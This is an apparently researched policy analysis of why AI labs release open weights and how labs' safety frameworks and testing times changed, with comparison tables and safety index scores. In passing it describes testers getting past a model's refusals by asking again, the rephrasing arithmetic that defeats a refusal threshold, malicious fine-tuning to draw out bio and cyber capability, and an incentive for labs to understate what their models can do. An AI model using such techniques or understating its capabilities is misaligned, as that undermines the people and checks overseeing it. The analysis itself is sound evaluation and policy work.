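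Meta's competitive position is a better explanation for the release. Meta was a challenger in 2023, and LeCun and Pineau were proposing a way for it to improve faster at lower cost. The leak also affected the decision, because it showed how eagerly developers would take up a free model and had already put a fairly good one beyond Meta's control. Beliefs about openness may have mattered too. LeCun argued for years that open AI was essential to diversity and democracy, and he kept doing so after Zuckerberg had become less enthusiastic. But LeCun had no power to decide, and it is hard to separate Zuckerberg's beliefs from Meta's interests.

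Founder control protected Zuckerberg from investors if the policy proved expensive. Any chief executive can order a release without asking shareholders, but one without a majority of the votes has to worry that shareholders who dislike the results will replace the board, and then the chief executive. In April 2024 Meta's shares fell by about 10% in a day after Zuckerberg said that its AI investments would take years to pay off. Three months later he released the weights of the most expensive model Meta had yet trained for free. Another chief executive might have been pressed to sell access to it instead, although there is no evidence that Meta's investors demanded this.

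Alphabet has a similar share structure but has not published the weights of its leading models. Larry Page holds 27.4% of its votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), so they have a majority if they vote together. Their Class B shares also carry ten votes each. Alphabet pays employees with a third class of shares that has no votes, so issuing more of them doesn't weaken the founders' control. A proposal for one vote per share won 31.1% of the vote in June 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by the data company sec-api, estimates that about 96% of the votes outside Class B supported it.

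Google kept the weights of its leading Gemini models private in these years, although it published the weights of smaller models. If founder control led to openness, Google should have been open too, because Page and Brin control it. Unlike Meta's founder, however, neither is chief executive, and they may take little part in release decisions. The board's executive committee, which consists of Page, Brin and chief executive Sundar Pichai, did not meet in 2025. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that founder control leads to openness when the founder also runs the company.

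A simpler explanation is that the two companies have different businesses. Both make most of their money from advertising, but Google also rents out computing power and AI models through its cloud division, which had revenue of $58.7 billion in 2025. Publishing the weights of its best model would let competing cloud companies offer the same product. Meta had no cloud business to protect. This explanation fits Zuckerberg's commercial argument and does not depend on how many votes the founders hold.

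Founder control also meant nobody could hold Zuckerberg to openness, because he had a majority of the votes each time Meta changed its approach. In July 2025, a year after his essay, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Meta's next leading model was closed, and in August 2026 the company published the weights of a smaller family, Muse Glimmer (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*).

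## 2023 to 2026: open weights from labs that are behind, whoever owns them

Between 2023 and 2026, a start-up in Paris, a hedge fund's research lab in Hangzhou, a phone maker, a chip company and a nonprofit in Seattle, like Meta, published the weights of language models. They had very different owners, but nearly all of them published when another developer had a better model and kept it on its own servers.

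### What a lab that is behind gains

Software companies were giving away programs they had paid to write long before AI labs did. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002) that a company can profit from this if it sells something else that people use alongside the free program. The extra profit has to exceed what the company would have earned by selling the program, so the strategy appeals most to companies that are too small to compete in the program's market or are falling behind the market leader. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) draws on later research that also treats openness as a competitive choice, made to cut costs or to reach price-sensitive customers.

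The most direct gain for an AI lab from releasing its weights is adoption. Few developers will pay for the fourth-best hosted model, but many will try it if they can download it, and some will build products on it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models the value of this adoption over two periods. In the first, a developer sets its fee and its degree of openness, and another company adapts the model for its own users. In the second, a rival offers a competing model. By then the company has learned from its users how to adapt the first model more cheaply, which gives it a reason to stay. The developer choosing how open to be is the established one, so the paper doesn't explain why challengers in particular open up, but it does show why a lab might give something up now to win users early.

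Outsiders also improve a published model, as LeCun and Pineau argued at Meta. Publishing helps a lab recruit too, since many researchers want their work to be visible. Lerner and Tirole had similarly argued that programmers contribute to open projects partly to impress future employers.

The last gain comes at the leader's expense, because a free model limits what anyone can charge for a hosted model that is no better. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, put the average cost of a task at $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has open weights, and $1.78 for Claude Opus 4.8, which doesn't. Claude was clearly the better model, with 56 points to DeepSeek's 44, but a customer with an easy task may not care. Cheaper AI helps phone makers and chip companies, as it helps Meta, because they earn their money elsewhere.

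A free model hurts the leader only if it can do the work that customers pay for. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work (which is surely too strong). By contrast, they judged that by August 2026 two newer Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

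Closed labs can defend themselves against open models by charging less. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), another economic model, predicts that a firm with a closed model will usually charge less than would maximize its current revenue, to slow the growth of the open alternative. In July 2026, only a week after the open GLM-5.2 set the mark at $0.32 per task, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each had a closed model that cost no more, according to Artificial Analysis. This fits the prediction, though the closed models may just have become cheaper to run.

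### When the strategy stops paying

Suppose a lab would earn 10 a year from hosted access if it kept its weights private, and 2 if it published them, because other companies would host the same model and push the price down. Publishing is worthwhile if adoption and the other gains are worth more than 8. A lab that would earn 500 from a closed model, and keep a fifth of that after publishing, needs gains worth more than 400. The gains probably grow as a model improves, but there is little reason to expect them to grow fiftyfold. *Open Sourcing GPTs* derives a cut-off of this kind, *q*\*. The firm publishes its model only while the model's quality is below *q*\*.

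In November 2026, more than 20 services offered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. The competing hosts' customers are evidence of adoption, but DeepSeek doesn't collect the money they pay.

A lab that stays behind the leader can also lose the benefit of releasing open weights. If another lab publishes a better model, the weaker free one attracts few users. Early adoption creates little loyalty if what customers learn about adapting one model works just as well on the next. And a lab with nothing else to sell needs a parent or investors who will keep paying for training.

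So a lab that follows its commercial interest should publish weights while it is behind, hold back whatever it can sell at a good price, and stop releasing the weights of its best models once it catches up.

### Ten developers and what they kept

The table compares developers with different owners to test whether labs that are behind release open weights whoever owns them. The positions in it are based partly on two sources. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first closed model to reach a given score and the open model that matched it. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that allow almost any use, including commercial use.

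| Developer and owner | Release | Position at the time | Licence | What it kept closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France, venture-backed) | Mixtral 8x22B, April 2024 | Below the first GPT-4, then 13 months old | Apache 2.0 | Mistral Large, its best model |
| xAI (private, controlled by Elon Musk) | Grok-1, March 2024; Grok 2.5, August 2025 | Both behind the leaders' models | Apache 2.0, then xAI's own | Newer Grok models |
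| DeepSeek (backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer) | R1, January 2025 | 130 days behind | MIT | Training data |
| Alibaba (listed) | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | Slightly below OpenAI's o3 | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3-Max |
| OpenAI (capped-profit company under a nonprofit) | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | A leader in hosted models, behind Chinese labs in open ones | Apache 2.0 | o3, GPT-5 and training data |
| Allen Institute for AI (nonprofit) | Olmo 3, November 2025 | Far behind | Apache 2.0 | Almost nothing |
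| Nvidia (listed chip maker) | Nemotron 3 Nano, December 2025 | A small model, far behind | Nvidia's own, commercial use allowed | Chip designs and much of the software for them |
| Moonshot (China, venture-backed) | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Joint first among open models, 6 points behind GPT-5.5 | Unrestricted, as Epoch AI classes it | Training data |
| Xiaomi (listed phone maker) | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, April 2026 | Level with Kimi K2.6 | MIT for its first MiMo model | Training data |
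| Amazon (listed) | Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days behind | Amazon's own, commercial use allowed | Its Trainium chips |

Listed companies, start-ups and a nonprofit all published weights, several under the same licence, so ownership doesn't distinguish these developers. In April 2026, a venture-backed start-up and a listed phone maker released models that both scored 54 on the index in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), behind GPT-5.5 at 60.

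xAI even changed its legal form between its two releases. It published Grok-1 as a benefit corporation and Grok 2.5 as an ordinary company. Its practice hardly changed. Grok-1 was a raw version without training for conversation, and xAI announced its successor eleven days later. When Grok 2.5 came out, customers could already use Grok 4, which xAI offered only as a hosted model. On both occasions xAI gave away something with little sales value left. The second licence was stricter, which may reflect the new legal form, or just xAI's wish to stop competitors from training on its work.

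Amazon published Ergo even though it has a bigger cloud business than Google. This complicates an explanation that seemed to fit Google, that a company with a cloud business won't publish a model because competing clouds could then sell it. Amazon (2026) said that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data, but Amazon also benefits if they run Ergo in its cloud. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports a price of $1 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $3 per million output tokens, and a speed of over 400 tokens per second on Amazon's own Trainium3 chips. Other clouds may host the model but don't have those chips.

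In the same coding comparison, which Amazon designed and ran, Ergo scored 65.4 and the closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Amazon would therefore have had difficulty selling Ergo at the leaders' prices, while Google had one of the leading models. Whether a company releases a model's weights seems to depend more on how good the model is than on whether the company runs a cloud.

Alibaba followed the prediction at first, then departed from it. It published many Qwen models but sold Qwen3-Max, its largest in 2025, only through an API, and did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus in spring 2026. By August, however, Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* counted Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models. Competition from other open models may explain the change. On Epoch AI's index, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 and Moonshot's free Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a difference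 within the margin of error. It is hard to charge a premium for a model when a free one is about as good.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI was a leader in hosted models in early 2025 and had published no language model weights since GPT-2. On 31 January, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman told users on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing the strategy wasn't the top priority. Two months later OpenAI announced that it would publish a model's weights.

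Altman then postponed the release twice. In June he moved it to later in the summer, saying the research team had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. On 11 July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it indefinitely to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He pointed out that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once they were out.

Only the second delay, which lasted about three weeks, counts as release caution, because the first was due to the model's quality. Moonshot published Kimi K2 the same day as Altman's announcement, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to see how its model compared. No evidence of this has come out, and OpenAI later described tests that match the reason Altman gave.

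According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the tests addressed two questions. The first was whether an attacker could train the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. OpenAI's safety framework requires strong safeguards before a model at that level is released. The second was whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

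To answer the first question, OpenAI did what an attacker might do and trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at harmful work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating threats and rewarded the model for doing them well while it could browse the web. For cyberattacks, OpenAI had the model write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

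Even these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area. On the second question, OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the model might slightly extend what open models could do in biology, and wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release it.

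Malicious fine-tuning is a much better test of open weights than checking whether a model refuses harmful requests, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. OpenAI also had more skill and computing power than most attackers. But it was judging its own model, and attackers can keep improving their methods for years after a release.

The second question sets a weaker standard. As with the staged release of GPT-2, each step can look minor while the total danger grows. The standard also makes OpenAI's caution depend on other labs, since each strong Chinese release gives OpenAI more room to publish.

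gpt-oss came out on 5 August under the Apache 2.0 licence, well below OpenAI's hosted models. Epoch AI puts gpt-oss-120b at 140.8, close to the 141.6 of o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had been selling since January. The full o3 scored 147.3, and GPT-5, which OpenAI launched as a hosted model two days after gpt-oss, scored 150. The estimate for gpt-oss is loose, with a range from 135 to 148. But tests by Artificial Analysis at the time, quoted by Willison (2025), gave a similar order, with gpt-oss-120b above o3-mini and below o3. It was the best American open model in those tests and ranked behind DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, both of which were considerably larger.

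OpenAI's open release was therefore about as capable as a small model it had been selling six months earlier, and probably lost it few sales. OpenAI had the same capped-profit structure when it stopped publishing weights in 2020 and when it started again in 2025, so its legal form doesn't explain either decision. It was behind in open models by 2025, and Altman's comments on Reddit suggest that DeepSeek's success had a lot to do with the decision to start again.

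### How far behind open models are

The economic argument depends on open models trailing closed ones, and several groups have measured the gap. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in scores averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

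Four months is generous to open models, because Epoch counted one as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also warned that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from the outside hosting services used for private tests, which sometimes run open models badly.

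The lag in hacking ability matters most for safety because it is roughly the time defenders have to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it with 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks. AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In one of the longer simulations, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

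AISI cautioned that the narrower range didn't mean open models would soon match the big jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Later tests support this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart found Moonshot's Kimi K3 to be the best open model at hacking, but far behind the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind on Epoch's own hacking index. Epoch's index and the earlier tests differ, so these results can't show whether the gap had widened since July.

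By then, open models could do real damage. Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had published in September, could build a working attack on a Firefox flaw by analyzing the security fix before users received it. This worked for six Firefox releases and cost about $1,000 each time.

In November 2026 Chinese developers with different kinds of owners held all the top places in Artificial Analysis' ranking of large open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led with 341 points. Hy4, from the listed games and messaging company Tencent, followed with 327, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from a hedge fund's lab, had 324. GLM-5.3 had 323, a model from the financial technology company Ant Group came next, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi, had 321.

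On 3 December, the closed Claude Fable 5.2 led the same index with a score of 368. Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was then 93 days behind the closed frontier and that Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. Raschka counted only publicly available models, so both may have been further behind the models that the leading labs had in-house.

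Moonshot openly released Kimi K3.1 Pro even though the model was closer to the frontier than most earlier open models had been. If labs stop releasing their best models openly as they catch up, Moonshot had not yet reached the point of doing so.

### Challengers that stay closed

Being behind doesn't always lead a lab to publish weights. Anthropic was behind OpenAI throughout 2023 and offered Claude only as a hosted model. Inflection AI, an American start-up, launched its first model that year as a chatbot without an API. xAI kept its newest models closed while trying to catch up, and Meta released Muse Spark as a hosted model in April 2026.

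Most of these companies had some way to charge for a model that wasn't the best. xAI could sell Grok to users of Musk's social network. Anthropic was winning business customers, and its founders also had safety reasons for keeping control of the weights. Competitive position therefore predicts openness better when it includes a lab's prospects of selling access, because a lab that is behind and expects few paying customers has the least to lose by giving its model away.

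Leading labs also publish weights, but usually for smaller models, as Google did with Gemma and OpenAI did with gpt-oss. These releases fit the same explanation, since neither company released the weights of its highest-earning model.

### Chinese policy as a rival explanation

A competing explanation for the Chinese releases is that the government wants them. Beijing has promoted open-source software in its official plans since 2021, and free models spread Chinese technology abroad. Competitive position alone doesn't explain why Chinese companies took every top place in the ranking, because many American labs were also behind the leaders.

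The policy applied to every company in China, but they still behaved differently. Baidu, a listed search company, defended closed models in 2024, when it considered itself a leader at home. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would publish its next generation of models. Alibaba published some Qwen models and kept others closed. Mistral and Amazon released weights without encouragement from Beijing. State support may have made openness easier for Chinese labs, but it doesn't explain the timing of Baidu's reversal, which competition from DeepSeek explains well.

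Chinese labs also have commercial reasons that American ones lack. American export controls restrict their supply of advanced chips, so they would struggle to host a model for users worldwide, and many foreign companies won't send data to servers in China. Publishing the weights solves both problems because customers can run the model themselves.

American policy put little pressure on open developers to be careful. In August 2026, the Trump administration told developers that it would not include open-weight models in its voluntary safety tests, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* called this a blind spot. The safeguards AISI encountered were also weak. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

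### Openness on principle

Some developers say they publish their models because they believe in openness. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that he saw open source as more of a cultural matter than a commercial one and that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models. He said this before R1 made the company famous, so it is better evidence of belief than a later explanation would be. He also said that openness helped attract talented people, which is an ordinary benefit for a challenger. DeepSeek was still publishing weights in autumn 2026, but it had never held a clear lead over the closed labs, so nobody knows whether it would keep its promise if it took the lead.

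Publishing training data and code may be a better sign of principle than publishing weights alone. Most commercial challengers keep their training data private, since releasing it would help competitors and win few extra users. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its data, training code and intermediate versions of its models so that other researchers can study how the models developed. A nonprofit with a research mission has good reason to do this, and legal form probably does matter here.

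But the institute was already a nonprofit in 2019, when it and the University of Washington held back the large versions of Grover, their news article generator, because they feared misuse. By the time it began releasing its Olmo models in 2024, far more capable models were free to download.

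## 2023 to early 2026: written release rules, exceptions for rivals and shorter testing

The leading labs also began to consider what others had already released, and eventually put this into their written rules. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each published a safety framework describing when a model would be too dangerous to release. By February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all added that they might take fewer precautions if their rivals did.

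### What stops a release, and who decides

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments to publish such frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had chosen in advance. Google DeepMind published its first framework that month. In February 2025, when the Seoul promise fell due, Meta published a framework and xAI published a draft. Companies with very different legal forms had made the same promise, so the existence of a framework is weak evidence about the effect of legal form. Government pressure better explains the timing of the later frameworks.

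Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks whether a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, help them hack computer systems, or speed up AI research. The framework covers risks of "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough.

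Company executives usually make the final decision. At Anthropic, the decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from company leaders makes recommendations that the leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the process. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

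| Lab and version | Legal form at the time | Main condition for holding a model back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Public benefit corporation with a trust | The model reaches a danger threshold before the required safeguards are ready |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | The model reaches High or Critical without adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Subsidiary of a listed company | The model reaches a danger threshold and Google lacks a convincing written case that it is safe |
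| Meta, February 2025 | Listed company | The model would significantly help with a catastrophic attack, and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough |
| xAI, August 2025 | Ordinary private company | The model answers one in twenty or more of the dangerous requests it should refuse |

The conditions aren't consistently stricter under one legal form than another. xAI's condition is the most precise, but that doesn't make it strict. If refusals were random and a model failed to refuse 5% of the time, someone who rephrased a request twenty times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The institute's reviewers gave xAI's framework a D and Anthropic's, which relies far more on judgement, a B-.

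### OpenAI's exception of April 2025

OpenAI added its clause about rivals in the second version of the framework, on 15 April 2025. If another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

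OpenAI's reason was that a rival's careless release raises the danger to everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If a criminal can get the same help from another chatbot, blocking it on ChatGPT prevents little harm but still hinders honest biologists. OpenAI had used a version of this argument in 2019 to justify publishing the full GPT-2.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and named Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, among those who responded to the new framework. The clause has at least two weaknesses. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, although it must publish evidence for one of them. The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's also becomes less demanding as the rival's safeguards get weaker. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival released an equally dangerous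 model with safeguards rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet that requirement. The rival couldn't use the same rule to justify going lower, because OpenAI would still be above it, so the clause prevents a downward spiral. But it allows one large drop unless OpenAI judges that the drop would meaningfully increase overall risk.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a response to a changing industry. The company introduced the clause six months before it restructured, so the new legal form can't have caused the change.

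Google DeepMind had made a related change in February 2025. It described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said whether it adopted them itself might depend on what others did. Meta's framework could have a similar effect without an explicit exception. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and a model is less likely to do that if a rival's model already offers the same help.

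### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic originally rejected this kind of reasoning. In its 2023 policy, it wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. It first made an exception in October 2024, in a footnote that *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* identified as new. Under the footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

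The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still made a firm promise about what would happen if a model needed stronger protection than the company could provide. Anthropic would first look for an equally safe temporary measure, such as blocking some answers. If it found none, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the risk was theft. For any new model of similar or greater ability, it wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", a set of protections against theft of the weights.

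On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing safeguards and promised to introduce regular reports on the overall risk of its models and a public list of safety goals that it did not consider binding.

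In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay, in some circumstances, models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. It will hold back such a model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and only while it believes it has "a significant lead". It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic can't yet match their protections. It has not promised to wait if a close competitor is careless, which may well be the most likely situation, since several labs have usually been within months of one another.

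Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was then the Responsible Scaling Officer, told Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped its original promises would lead to a treaty or legislation. He also thought Anthropic would lose credibility on AI risks if it stopped training frontier models. Some early backers, by contrast, had believed its strategy was to stay behind the frontier.

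Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate this kind of policy and led the rewrite, gave another reason. He said the old commitments had created pressure to understate what models could do, because a finding of danger could trigger a pause. He may be right about the incentive, but the change that lets staff report a danger more frankly also makes their report less likely to lead to a pause.

Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, accepted that the argument was logical on its own terms but thought Anthropic's "cannot" should read "will not". In his view, the principle that a lab should not build what it cannot make safe was "dead". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the think tank GovAI wrote that their first reaction was rather negative, but they stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection.

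People also disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause regardless of what others did, and said the company was responsible for that. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that the old text had clearly presented its commitments as unconditional, and that making them conditional was a massive change. The commenter is right about the main text, which called the policy "a public commitment". But readers in 2025 could have learned from the seventeenth footnote that Anthropic might lower its requirements because of a rival.

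The Long-Term Benefit Trust had no power to prevent the change, because Anthropic's board approves new versions of the policy and only has to consult the trustees. But the trustees gained some influence over how Anthropic uses the exception that replaced its old promise. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that other labs already pose, both the board and the Trust must now approve the risk report. In April 2026 Anthropic also let the Trust request outside reviews of these reports and gave it a say in who conducts them.

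Anthropic's reasoning in the appendix is also close to the competitive explanation of release caution. The company says in effect that it can promise to wait when it is ahead, because it then loses less by waiting and the wait does more good. A critic would call this ordinary commercial behaviour and Anthropic would call it the only kind of caution that reduces risk, but they would predict the same releases.

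The Future of Life Institute concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and some of its reviewers said this had undermined frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that voluntary rules were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, Meta is a listed company and Google DeepMind belongs to one, so the cause was probably something they shared. Competition is the obvious candidate, and both OpenAI and Anthropic cited their rivals' conduct.

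### From six months of testing to a few days

How well a rule requiring safety tests works also depends on how much time testers get. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, after more than six months of testing and safety work. For GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, staff completed the main tests for catastrophic risks in about a week, according to The Washington Post. Some employees said they felt pressure to finish in time for the launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

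In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine o3, its next major model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

A few days later, OpenAI wrote automated testing into its April framework. The company said that more frequent releases required tests that could keep up, and that slower, deeper studies would periodically check the automated results. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted how soon the framework had followed the reports of shorter reviews.

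The two figures don't fairly measure how thorough the testing was. OpenAI had to invent many of its tests for GPT-4, and it spent part of the six months making the model safer. It could reuse those tests later, and o3's testers already knew much more about what such models could do. More time between tests can also improve them. In October 2024, Anthropic moved from comprehensive testing every three months to every six because, it said, the shorter interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing well. But automated tests mostly look for dangers that someone has already thought of. If GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its abilities, a few days was probably too short to find comparable surprises in a stronger model.

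OpenAI's testing times shortened between GPT-4 and o3, although its legal form stayed the same and the nonprofit remained in control. Over the same period, the number of strong competitors changed, as did the number of models OpenAI released each year.

### Safety reports that came late or not at all

When labs release a model, they usually report their safety tests in a system card, which some companies call a model card. In spring and summer 2025, three labs released important models without one.

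Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card on 16 April. It said that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model internally, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. Google had also called Bard experimental in 2023. In August 2025, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

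OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. This reason is more defensible than Google's, since OpenAI already had stronger models in use, but it still lets the developer decide which of its models outsiders can read about.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and presented it as the most capable model in the world. It published no system card that day, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results until 20 August, six weeks after the release. It published its final safety framework on the same day, so Grok 4 had come out when xAI had only a draft.

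A lab may have run its tests without publishing a system card, and publishing one on time does not show that it was careful. Anthropic published a long system card with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model, so that the standard no longer covered employees with access to the systems holding the weights. Anthropic argued that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk, because attackers were more likely to trick the public version into helping them.

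The three labs with late or missing reports were a listed company's subsidiary, a company under a nonprofit and an ordinary private company. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers, whatever their legal form, to publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

### Do the scores follow legal form?

Two indices compare the labs more systematically. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025 by a team led from Stanford, scores 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no questions about how each company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, but the team had also changed the questions and the list of companies.

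The *AI Safety Index* has a wider scope, with 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

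| Company | Legal form in mid-2026 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | 2.66 (C+) | 46 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | 2.28 (C) | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of a listed company | 2.01 (C) | 41 (Google) |
| Meta | Listed company | 1.32 (D+) | 31 |
| Z.ai | Listed company | 0.88 (D-) | Not scored |
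| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a listed company | 0.87 (D-) | 26 (Alibaba) |
| xAI | Ordinary company, part of SpaceX | 0.65 (F) | 14 |
| DeepSeek | Private company | 0.47 (F) | 32 |
| Mistral | Private company | 0.33 (F) | 18 |

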